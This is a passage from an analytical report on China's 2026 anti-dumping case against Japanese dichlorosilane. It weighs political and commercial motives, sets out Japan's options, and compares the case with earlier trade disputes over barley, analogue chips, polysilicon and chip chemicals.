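| 7 January 2026 | The ministry opens the DCS case |
| 24 February 2026 | China puts 40 Japanese entities on two export control lists |
| 29 June 2026 | China lists 40 Japanese entities in a new round |
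| 7 September 2026 | The ministry issues its preliminary ruling on DCS |
| 19 November 2026 | Takaichi leaves a summit in China without formal talks with President Xi Jinping |

China said the entities it listed in June were contributing to Japan's "remilitarisation", according to AsiaOne's *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026). *China and Japan Tensions* (Watanabe, Mita and Walker, 2026), quoting the Associated Press, reports that China put 20 of them, including several divisions of Mitsubishi Corporation, on its control list, which bars them from receiving Chinese dual-use items. China put the other 20 on a watch list. Exporters may still sell to those 20 but need a separate licence for each deal and must submit a risk assessment and a written promise to follow the rules.

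Even a Japanese company on neither list depends on Chinese officials, who can delay a licence without refusing it. China was already slowing shipments in late 2025, before the formal ban, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). China's rare earth controls cover yttrium, and Johnson and Yoshida report that China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier.

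The DCS measure leaves officials much less room to block individual shipments, since any importer that pays the deposit gets its gas. The ministry also had to collect evidence from exporters and publish its reasons before imposing the deposit, while Japanese manufacturers waiting for yttrium have no comparable procedure.

Both governments cautiously tried to improve relations in the autumn. Takaichi called China an important neighbour in a policy speech, and experts thought the two sides were testing whether they could repair ties, according to CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi's 'important neighbour' message to China* (2026). President Trump had urged Xi in September to mend relations with Japan and lift the export curbs, according to a Hong Kong newspaper cited in Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*.

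In November, Takaichi travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, her first visit to China since the dispute began. She and Xi shook hands at the opening (*PM Takaichi, China's Xi Shake Hands as APEC Summit Opens*, 2026), but she left the next day without a formal meeting with him, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*. There has been no public sign of a breakthrough since.

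### What the timing can show

Journalists linked the DCS case to this dispute from the beginning. In January, Jiji Press' *China Launches Antidumping Probe on Japanese Compound* described the investigation as apparently intended to increase economic pressure on Japan. In September, Jiji Press' *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan* again described the ruling as part of a pressure campaign, and the Associated Press report in Fortune called the investigation one of "various measures against Japan". Neither September report offers evidence of the motive beyond the sequence of events, so their repetition of the claim does little to support it.

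The sequence is suggestive because the export ban and the opening of the DCS case were the ministry's first two numbered announcements of 2026, issued on consecutive days. The ministry had 60 days from the application, or until 6 February, to decide whether to open the case, which gave it about 40 working days. If it had chosen one of those days at random, it would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of picking the day of the ban or the day after.

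This calculation probably overstates how remarkable the coincidence was. The ministry needed time to check the application, which rules out the first days, and the week after the New Year holiday is a natural time to publish decisions. China also took so many steps against Japan that winter that another opening date might have looked just as suspicious. It is still reasonable to suspect that officials coordinated the two announcements, or at least saw no reason to keep them apart, but they could have moved the opening by only about a month in either direction.

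The date of the application matters more. The petitioner applied 31 days after Takaichi's remarks. By the time the case opened, it had given the ministry a market survey of prices in Japan, figures on Japanese imports and evidence of its own losses. A company could assemble this file in a month if it already had the survey, but petitions usually take several months to prepare, so the petitioner probably began work before Takaichi spoke. Records showing when it hired its lawyers or ordered the survey could settle the question, but none are public.

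The petition's data end in June 2025, which is slightly more evidence that drafting began early, in the summer or autumn. A company that began in November could have used figures up to September, though it might have preferred complete half-year accounts.

The data's 2022 start date is much weaker evidence, because a WTO committee recommends that injury investigations cover at least three years. Even a petition started the day after Takaichi's speech would probably have gone back to 2022. The petitioner's losses and the fall in Japanese prices it complained of do count against a purely political explanation, because both began well before the dispute.

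The pace of the investigation also looks ordinary. Chinese and WTO rules forbid provisional measures during the first 60 days of a case, so the ministry could have imposed deposits from about 8 March 2026, but it waited another six months. A government that wanted to punish Japan quickly would probably have imposed them sooner, though a slow case can keep pressure on Japanese companies for longer.

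### Why Japan, and why a chip material

Japanese companies supplied nearly 81% of China's DCS imports on average between 2022 and 2024, according to Geopolitechs' summary of the petition. Any Chinese producer seeking relief from imports would have started with Japan, so the petition's naming only Japan is weak evidence that someone chose the country before the product.

The petitioner did leave out a significant amount of competition. If Japan's share was also 81% in 2024, other countries supplied about 69 tonnes:

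292.75 ÷ 0.81 − 292.75 = 68.7

That is probably more than the petitioner sold in China that year. The petitioner might have had a good reason to omit those suppliers, for example if they charged fair prices or sold mainly to customers it could not serve. The ministry could make the choice of Japan alone look less political by publishing the prices of the other imports.

China's anti-dumping cases have often covered Japan together with other exporters. A 2024 case on copolymer polyoxymethylene, a plastic, covered the European Union, the United States, Taiwan and Japan. Another that year, on halogenated butyl rubber, covered Canada, Japan and India. Both began more than a year before Takaichi's remarks, so China has investigated Japanese chemicals without a quarrel over Taiwan.

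A more specific theory links the choice of a chip material to photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns. In late November 2025, there were unconfirmed reports that Japan was considering halting photoresist shipments. Geopolitechs suggested in January that the DCS case might be a warning that Japanese companies would suffer most from such a ban. The timing fits, since the petitioner applied about two weeks after the reports. Shin-Etsu also sells both DCS and photoresists.

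The case for reading the deposits as a threat, however, is rather weak. The trade in DCS is so small that a charge on it would hardly deter Tokyo from a decision about photoresists. China would also have had little time to prepare the petition in response. The deposits could still signal that China is willing to act against Japanese chip suppliers. *China Imposes Provisional Anti-Dumping Measures of Up to 99.2%* (Seo, 2026) reports that analysts saw the tensions spreading to supply chains for advanced industries.

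Industrial policy, rather than Taiwan, could explain the same choice. China wants its chipmakers to depend less on foreign materials, and it has a producer with a large idle plant. A duty on the dominant foreign supplier helps that producer find customers. If that was the motive, the government might well have supported the case even if relations with Japan had been good.

### How often both countries bring anti-dumping cases

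China opened at least four new anti-dumping cases in 2025, none of them against Japan. In April it began investigating X-ray tubes for CT scanners from the United States and India. It opened a case on pea starch from Canada in August, then cases on analogue chips from the United States and pecans from the United States and Mexico in September. The DCS case was its first of 2026.

These numbers show that China uses the procedure regularly, but not so often that a new case against Japan would go unnoticed. They do little to prove that any one case is purely commercial, since China was in trade disputes with both the United States and Canada in 2025. When a country uses the same law for ordinary trade protection and for retaliation, the number of cases cannot show which purpose a particular case serves.

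Japan also brings anti-dumping cases against Chinese goods. In March 2025, well before the Taiwan dispute, its cabinet approved a provisional duty of 95.2% on Chinese graphite electrodes, according to METI. Japan had been investigating the electrodes, which steelmakers use in electric furnaces, since April 2024. The rate is close to China's 99.2% on DCS, so a very high rate alone is poor evidence of a political motive.

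In June 2026 Japan also provisionally found that Chinese and Taiwanese companies were dumping a type of nickel-bearing stainless steel. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the minister announced on 19 June plans for provisional duties of up to about 45% on Chinese steel and 21% on Taiwanese steel. The duties ran from 9 July to 8 November, under a cabinet order that METI (2026) announced. Few people would see the duties on Taiwanese steel as political punishment, which suggests that anti-dumping duties alone don't show a political motive.

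China may have imposed the DCS deposits in response to the steel duties. The duties cannot explain why China opened the DCS case, because it did so five months before Japan's finding. They might have made the ministry less lenient in September, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### The petitioner's motive and the government's decision

The petitioner had an obvious commercial motive, because its plant was mostly idle and a Chinese duty would force its competitors to charge far more. It could also have chosen when to file, since a company that had been preparing a petition might reasonably have expected a warmer reception at the ministry in December 2025 than a year earlier. That would be business opportunism and would not require any instruction from the government. There is no public evidence that officials asked the company to apply.

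The ministry could not easily reject a properly supported application. Officials had more freedom to decide when to open the case, whether to hold a hearing, whether to demand deposits before the final ruling and how high to set them. They refused the hearing and demanded the maximum deposits, which hurt the Japanese side. But they also gave Air Liquide Japan extra time and used some of Denal Silane's own figures, which produced a lower rate.

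Judging whether politics influenced these choices requires knowing how the ministry treats exporters from countries on good terms with China. If it usually sets their deposits at the full dumping margin and refuses them hearings before a preliminary ruling, its treatment of the Japanese companies was normal. If it is usually more flexible with them, the case for a political motive is much stronger.

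Most likely, a company with a genuine grievance applied for its own reasons, and the dispute removed any diplomatic reason for the ministry to hold back. Officials may also have timed the opening of the case to add to the pressure on Japan. The petitioner's losses, the likely preparation time and the tiny value of the trade make it harder to believe that Beijing invented the case to punish Takaichi.

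### What Japan can do

#### Arguing in the investigation

Japan can still take part in the investigation. Its embassy registered as an interested party, though the ministry lists no comments from the embassy before the ruling. The deadline for written comments on that ruling has passed, but the embassy or the companies can still ask for a hearing and respond when the ministry discloses the facts behind its final decision.

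They would do best to contest injury, because a finding of no injury would end the case for every Japanese company. They could press the ministry to explain how much of the petitioner's loss came from its oversized plant, and to publish the prices of DCS from other countries. Accusing China of retaliation would be less useful, because even clear proof of a political motive would not cancel a duty if the ministry had properly shown dumping, injury and a link between them.

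The regulations let the companies challenge final rulings and duties by asking the ministry to reconsider or by suing in a Chinese court, so these remedies are little help while the deposits are still provisional.

#### A complaint at the WTO

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so Shin-Etsu would need the Japanese government to act for it. Japan would first request consultations with China. If these didn't settle the dispute within 60 days, Japan could normally ask for a panel.

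A complaint against the deposits alone would have to meet extra conditions. Under Article 17.4 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, a country may challenge a provisional measure only if it has a significant impact and the country believes the measure breaks Article 7.1. That article requires a properly opened investigation, an adequate opportunity for companies to comment, a preliminary finding of dumping and injury, and a judgement that the measure is necessary. Japan could argue that China did not explain why the deposits were necessary. China could reply that the trade is too small for the impact to be significant.

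Time is an even bigger problem, because the deposits cannot last beyond June 2027. In the stainless steel dispute, the panel reported 22 months after Japan requested it. If Japan asked for consultations over DCS in December 2026 and for a panel 60 days later, a panel working at the same speed would report around the end of 2028. Japan would therefore do better to wait for a final duty, which could last five years, and challenge the whole ruling.

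China could not easily block the result by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so in many disputes the losing country can leave the case unresolved by appealing. But China and Japan both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which China co-founded in 2020 and Japan joined in March 2023. Its members agree to send appeals to arbitrators instead.

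Even if Japan won a WTO case outright, China would normally have to correct the measure only from then on, without refunding what importers had already paid. The potential gain is also small, because losing every DCS sale in China would cost Japanese companies only about a quarter of METI's estimate for the stainless steel duties. Tokyo might still bring a case to discourage similar duties on more valuable chip materials.

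#### Negotiation and retaliation

A political settlement could be faster. Xi's government could encourage the ministry to accept a price undertaking from the Japanese exporters, which would remove the charge without China having to admit a mistake. But DCS seems to be a low priority in the talks known so far. Trump reportedly asked Xi about the export curbs, and in October Mao responded to a Financial Times report about Japan's request for American help with rare earths.

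Japan has also been trying to reduce its dependence on China. On 28 October Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to cooperate on critical minerals, according to Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*. The agreement may strengthen Japan's position in later negotiations, but it will not bring DCS exporters new customers.

Retaliation would be risky because WTO rules do not allow Japan to punish China on its own for a suspected breach. Japan would first have to win a dispute, wait for China to fail to comply, and get the WTO's permission. It could then withdraw concessions only up to the value of the trade it had lost. Japan can open more anti-dumping cases of its own, but it would need evidence of dumping and injury in each one.

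Restrictions on photoresists would put far more pressure on China. Japan leads the market for the most advanced types, though Geopolitechs argues that South Korean suppliers could replace many of the simpler ones. Tokyo would probably have to justify the restrictions on security grounds, and Japanese companies would lose sales worth much more than their DCS sales. Many of them want to stay in the Chinese market. In an October survey by PwC Japan, cited by Johnson and Yoshida, 49% of respondents planned to keep their existing operations in China, up from 39% a year earlier, while 23% were considering moving production or procurement elsewhere.

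## What earlier trade disputes suggest

Duties that China imposes during a political quarrel can end when the quarrel does or last long after it. China dropped its duties on Australian barley after three years, when relations improved. Its duties on American and South Korean polysilicon have been in force since 2014, through two trade truces with Washington. Two other cases fall between these extremes: an investigation of American analogue chips, which stalled after a truce, and a dispute in which Japan restricted sales of chip chemicals to South Korea.

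### Australian barley, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 China imposed a 73.6% anti-dumping duty and a 6.9% anti-subsidy duty on Australian barley, 80.5% in all. It accused Australia of selling the grain below cost and subsidising its farmers, according to China Briefing's *China Removes Barley Tariffs on Australia*.

The ministry had opened the case in November 2018, and it ruled on 18 May 2020, a day before the 18-month limit. Many commentators took the duties as punishment because the Australian government had angered Beijing a month earlier by calling for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. That quarrel may have influenced the result, but it does not explain the date of the ruling or the start of the case, which came seventeen months before the call for an inquiry. Relations were already poor in 2018, when Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks.

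The duties stopped Australian barley exports to China. These had peaked at 6.3 million tonnes in 2016–17, according to AgroSpectrum Asia, and were still worth about A$916 million in 2018–19, according to the Australian Government's *Resolution of barley dispute with China*. Chinese buyers turned to other exporters, including Canada and France, and Australian growers found other customers, such as Saudi Arabia.

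Australia complained to the WTO about China's barley duties in December 2020. In April 2023, before the panel published any findings, the two governments agreed that Australia would suspend the dispute while China quickly reviewed the duties. China removed them on 5 August 2023, six days before Australia's deadline for reviving the case, as InDaily Queensland's *China drops its Aussie barley tariffs after three years and $1 billion* (2023) reports. The ministry said that changes in the Chinese barley market had made the duties unnecessary, according to Australian Grape & Wine's *China Barley duties removed*.

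This let China end the duties without admitting a mistake. The WTO panel's five-page report, published later that month, ends by recording the settlement, so it gives Japan no legal precedent to use over DCS. Australian ministers credited the WTO process with the result. The case probably helped, because China risked losing it, but it had been pending for more than two years before China agreed to the review. The two countries had also been repairing relations since Australia elected a new government in May 2022.

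### The 2025 investigation of American analogue chips

Analogue chips process signals such as sound, temperature and pressure, and manage electric power. On 13 September 2025 the ministry opened an anti-dumping case on certain analogue chips from the United States, a day before the two countries resumed trade talks in Madrid. TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) lists Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and Onsemi as the targets and gives the alleged dumping margin as over 300%.

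A provincial chip industry association had filed the evidence. It said imports of the chips rose 37% between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell 52%, according to Yicai's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector*. In its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation*, the ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress China's chip and AI industries before it discussed the investigation. The ministry has made no comparable statement about Taiwan in the DCS case.

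Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the anti-dumping ones. This is the American account, and China has published no notice ending the case.

There is no public sign of a ruling or an extension either. The US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance estimated in *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips* that the final ruling would come on 13 September 2026, a year after the case opened. That date has passed. If the ministry extended the case without attracting notice, it would have until 13 March 2027 to finish. More likely it stopped work after the truce, but the lack of news doesn't show whether it closed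 the case or only paused it.

The investigation is not known to have led to any deposits on American chips, but their prices rose anyway, for other reasons. Texas Instruments raised prices on more than 3,300 products in June 2025 and more than 60,000 in August, and Analog Devices followed in February 2026 with an average increase of about 15%, according to the Chinese news site 环球网. The complaint about falling prices was therefore already becoming outdated when the ministry took it up.

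The truce did not protect every American product. On 25 September 2025, twelve days after the chip case, the ministry opened a case on pecans from the United States and Mexico. It continued through the truce, and in August 2026 the ministry found dumping and injury and imposed provisional measures, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues preliminary anti-dumping ruling on pecans from Mexico, U.S.* (2026). The obvious difference is that the White House had listed the chip cases, but not the pecan case, in its terms.

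Chip companies also had much more at stake than Japanese DCS producers do. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, Texas Instruments reported revenue of $17.68 billion, about 20% of it from customers headquartered in China. That is about $3.5 billion for one company, nearly 400 times what Chinese customers spent on Japanese DCS in 2024. Japanese negotiators therefore have much less reason to raise DCS with Xi than American negotiators had to raise the chip case.

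The truce is temporary. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods by only two months and kept a separate 10% tariff, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). It also extended a pause in its export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, and is waiting to see how Washington enforces new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If the truce broke down, China could pursue a case on analogue chips again, though it might need a new application if the old case has lapsed.

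### Solar-grade polysilicon since 2014

Polysilicon is the raw material for most solar cells, and producers commonly make it from trichlorosilane, which is also a starting material for DCS. China opened an anti-dumping case on American and South Korean polysilicon in July 2012, two months after the United States announced preliminary anti-dumping duties on Chinese solar cells. The timing looked like retaliation, but South Korea had no part in the solar cell dispute, and Chinese producers had a commercial reason to want protection from both countries.

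The duties began on 20 January 2014, at 53.3% to 57% for American companies and 2.4% to 48.7% for South Korean ones. They have since increased and now span three five-year terms.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Duties begin for five years |
| November 2017 | South Korean rates change to between 4.4% and 113.8% |
| January 2019 | The ministry opens a review, and the duties stay in force during it |
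| January 2020 | China renews the duties for five years |
| January 2025 | The ministry opens another review |
| January 2026 | China renews the duties for five more years |

Chinese producers drove this process. Four of them asked for the increase in the South Korean rates because they believed that dumping had grown well beyond the original duties, according to the ministry's *MOFCOM Announcement No. 78 of 2017 on Ruling of the Midterm Review* (2017). Six applied for the 2019 review, according to Bernreuter Research's *New Chinese review of duties on polysilicon from USA and Korea*.

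The latest decision came on 13 January 2026, six days after the DCS case opened. The ministry found in *Ministry of Commerce Announcement No. 3 of 2026* (2026) that dumping and injury would probably continue or recur without the duties, so the Tariff Commission extended them for five years from 14 January at unchanged rates. China also kept a separate anti-subsidy duty of up to 2.1% on American polysilicon, according to TaiyangNews' *China Extends Anti-Dumping Duties On US, South Korean Polysilicon*. By January 2031 the anti-dumping duties will have lasted 17 years, across three five-year terms and two review years.

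Diplomacy has made little difference to China's polysilicon duties. On 15 January 2020 the United States and China signed the "Phase One" agreement, which paused their tariff war, and China renewed the duties four days later. China renewed them again in 2026, less than three months after a truce in which, according to the United States, it promised to end its chip investigations.

The effect on trade varied with the duty rate. OCI, a South Korean producer with a 4.4% rate, could keep selling to China, while a rate of 113.8% more than doubles the cost of a shipment. American companies at first avoided much of the burden because Chinese factories could import polysilicon duty-free if they exported the products made from it. China began ending this exemption in September 2014. The American producer REC Silicon stopped making solar-grade polysilicon at its Washington State plant in 2019 and blamed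 its loss of access to the Chinese market.

China made roughly a third of the world's polysilicon when the duties began and now makes more than nine tenths. The duties explain at most part of that increase, since Chinese producers also had cheap electricity, state support and a huge domestic solar panel industry. Even an industry this dominant, which hardly seems to need protection, can ask for the duties to be renewed, because the legal test is whether dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without them.

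China exempted the purer polysilicon that chipmakers use from its polysilicon duties in 2014 and in every later decision. The duties fell instead on solar manufacturers, which could buy from large Chinese suppliers. In the DCS case, the ministry is requiring deposits on a chipmaking material, and the buyers have fewer approved alternatives.

### Japan's restrictions on chip chemicals for South Korea

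Japan applied the pressure in July 2019, when its trade ministry, METI, announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each sale of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers clean and etch wafers with hydrogen fluoride, and display makers use fluorinated polyimide, a tough, clear plastic. Samsung, SK Hynix and LG had built complex supply chains around these materials, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains*.

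Japan, which set no tariff or quota, said that trust between the two countries had broken down and that it had concerns about South Korea's management of sensitive exports. The South Korean government saw Japan's measures as retaliation, because in late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. South Korea complained to the WTO in September 2019.

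Japan supplied about 70% or more of the world's output of the three materials, according to Arab News' *Tokyo's curbs on high-tech materials exports to South Korea could backfire*, so it appeared to hold a very strong position. The risk was that Korean customers would stop depending on Japan. A source at a Japanese supplier told the newspaper that those customers had recognised the need for change and were already acting on it.

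Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, used monthly trade data to estimate how Japan's export controls affected its trade with South Korea. They compared Japan's exports of each restricted material to South Korea with its exports of the same material to other countries and of other products to South Korea. This helps separate the effect of the controls from a fall in hydrogen fluoride exports to all countries or weaker Korean demand for all chemicals. The method still assumes that, without the controls, the restricted trade would have followed the same trend as the rest.

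Makioka and Zhang found that Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, but found no such fall for photoresist or fluorinated polyimide. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they also found that Japan sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States, which made up for some of the lost trade.

The result for photoresist needs some caution because Japan restricted only certain advanced types, while the study's trade codes also cover ordinary photoresists and other photographic chemicals. A fall in sales of the advanced types might not show in the total. Japan also began approving licences for photoresist within weeks, so Korean chipmakers could keep buying it.

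The three materials also differ in how hard they are to copy. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that when the controls began, the Korean company Soulbrain already supplied hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and SK Hynix and was building a plant to match Japanese purity. In January 2020 the South Korean government announced that Soulbrain could make high-purity hydrogen fluoride in quantity. By contrast, the Japanese supplier Tokyo Ohka Kogyo told the Taipei Times that a new photoresist takes up to two years to develop.

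Evidence from company accounts supports the same conclusion. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean firms before and after the controls and Seoul's subsidies in response. Firms that could make the restricted materials did not increase research spending but did add tangible assets, such as plant and equipment. This would be expected if they already knew how to make the materials and mainly needed more capacity or a more willing customer. The study covers only listed firms, so it could miss research at smaller private suppliers. Neither the study nor the trade figures show which gas or acid a particular Samsung production line uses.

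The controls ended as part of a political settlement. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in 2022, proposed compensating the forced labour victims through a Korean foundation. He met Japan's prime minister in Tokyo on 16 March 2023. A week later Japan lifted the special licensing rules, which had lasted three years and eight months, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint.

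### How the DCS case compares

| Case | Restricts | Buyers' alternatives | Outcome | Producers' interest in keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian barley | Imports | Many exporting countries | Ended by settlement | Weak |
| American analogue chips | Imports, if China had ruled | Chinese makers of simpler chips | No visible progress since the truce | Strong |
| Polysilicon | Imports | Large Chinese producers | In force to January 2031 | Strong |
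| Japanese chip chemicals | Exports | Good for hydrogen fluoride, poor for advanced photoresist | Ended by settlement | None |
| Japanese DCS | Imports | Chinese gas, after qualification | Final ruling pending | Strong |

#### Imports or exports

Export restrictions worry buyers more than import charges do. If Japan refused a licence for hydrogen fluoride, a Korean chipmaker could not get the chemical by paying extra, so it needed another source whatever the price. A Chinese chipmaker can keep buying Japanese DCS by paying the deposit, so the measure is likely to push buyers towards local suppliers more slowly than Japan's controls did.

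Who wants a restriction to end also depends on whether it limits exports or imports. Japan's export controls hurt its own suppliers and helped their Korean competitors, so the Japanese industry had good reason to welcome a settlement. A Chinese duty on DCS imports would help a Chinese producer at the expense of Japanese ones, and the Chinese producer would lobby to keep it.

#### Switching suppliers

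DCS imports are unlikely to collapse as barley imports did, even though the barley duty of 80.5% was almost the same as Denal Silane's deposit rate of 80.8%. Barley buyers could order from another country at once, whereas a chipmaker has to qualify a new gas first. The gas is also such a small part of a chipmaker's costs that the company can keep buying it at the higher price in the meantime.

Hydrogen fluoride is a better guide to the longer term. Like DCS, it is a simple compound that chipmakers value for its purity, and a local supplier was already selling it to the main customers when the dispute began. Photoresist, by contrast, is a mixture that the supplier adjusts to the customer's process. Chinese companies already make DCS, and some chipmakers have approved their product, so Japanese suppliers could lose a large part of this market over several years. Australian barley returned to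 China within months of the duties ending, but Japanese DCS might not, because chipmakers would already have approved Chinese gas.

#### A diplomatic settlement

China could drop the case, because the ministry may end any investigation it considers unsuitable to continue. The barley review shows that the ministry can find an acceptable reason to drop a case even after a final duty has been in force for years.

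Both completed settlements took more than three years and followed a change of government in the country under pressure. If that pattern held, the DCS exporters might have to wait for Takaichi to leave office. The analogue chip case reached a truce seven weeks after it opened, but the United States had tariffs and chip controls to bargain with. Japan's best hope is probably to have DCS included by name in a wider deal, since the pecan exporters gained nothing from a truce that left them out.

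If the ministry extends the DCS case in January, the announcement alone will not show whether officials need time to examine difficult evidence or want to keep the measure available as a bargaining chip. In September 2026, shortly after talks between China and the United States, the ministry extended two investigations of American trade barriers to 27 December, citing their complexity, according to The News International's *China extends US trade barrier investigations to December 27 amid ongoing talks* (2026).

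#### Who gains from keeping the duty

In this respect DCS looks most like polysilicon. The petitioner has a large plant whose capacity it needs to use, and it could apply to renew a duty that is about to expire. China's barley growers, by contrast, supplied only a small part of the barley the country used, and a chamber of commerce had petitioned on their behalf. Brewers and feed makers wanted Australian barley, so China lost little domestically by lifting the duties.

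If China imposed a five-year duty on DCS in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032. An application for renewal could keep it in force during a further year of review, and a successful one would extend it to January 2038. Chinese chipmakers would be the natural opponents, but they would have little reason to fight a duty that costs their whole industry a few million dollars a year. Polysilicon producers were a large industry, with several big companies behind each application. The DCS petitioner is a much smaller business, so the ministry would lose less by turning it down.

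### Why four cases cannot give a probability

Two of the four earlier measures ended in settlements, but four cases are too few to reliably estimate the chance that a DCS duty would end the same way. Even if the four were a random sample of similar disputes, the 95% confidence interval for the settlement rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

These cases are also not a random sample. The barley and Japanese chemicals cases are well known because of the disputes around them and how those disputes ended. A case that opens during a dispute and leads to an ordinary duty attracts much less attention, so a list of well-known cases probably contains too many settlements.

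In April 2018, during the first Trump administration's trade dispute with China, the ministry demanded deposits of 178.6% on American sorghum, a grain for animal feed. A month later, as the two governments negotiated, it dropped the case and ordered customs to return the money, saying that the duties would raise costs for Chinese consumers. Someone who picked sorghum instead of polysilicon as the precedent might conclude that China uses deposits mostly as leverage in negotiations. Sorghum does show that China can drop a case at the stage DCS has now reached. But the ministry's stated reason is weaker for DCS, because the gas is a much smaller share of chipmakers' costs than feed is of Chinese livestock farmers' costs.

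Estimating a probability would require a full list of Chinese anti-dumping cases, a measure, chosen before looking at the results, of China's relations with each target country, and a comparison with similar cases from calmer periods. The comparison would also have to account for prices, import volumes and the health of the Chinese industry, because a bad year for trade can bring both diplomatic quarrels and genuine dumping.

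In the closest broad study, Zhang (2017) found that politically connected Chinese manufacturers were significantly more likely to file anti-dumping petitions and to obtain a final finding of dumping. The study matched anti-dumping filings with data on manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, and counted a firm as connected if it had state-owned capital or came under the central or a provincial government.

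This supports the suspicion that politics can influence Chinese anti-dumping rulings, but the study does not test whether China uses them to punish foreign governments. Connected firms may also be larger and better able to afford lawyers, and the study can adjust only for the differences it measures. Its data end almost two decades before the DCS petition. The petitioner's parent is a listed company controlled by a private shareholder, so it may not count as connected by Zhang's definition. If it doesn't, the study offers no particular reason to think that connections won the petitioner the ruling.

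China's newest case against Japan is also hard to explain by diplomacy alone. Law360's *China Opens Antidumping Probes Of EU, Japanese Materials* reports that the ministry began investigating rubber-making chemicals from both Japan and the European Union in November 2026. With DCS, that makes two cases against Japan in 2026 after none in 2025, which fits a campaign of pressure. But a government that wanted only to punish Tokyo over Taiwan would not have needed to include European companies, which suggests that Chinese producers' complaints about competitors matter as well.
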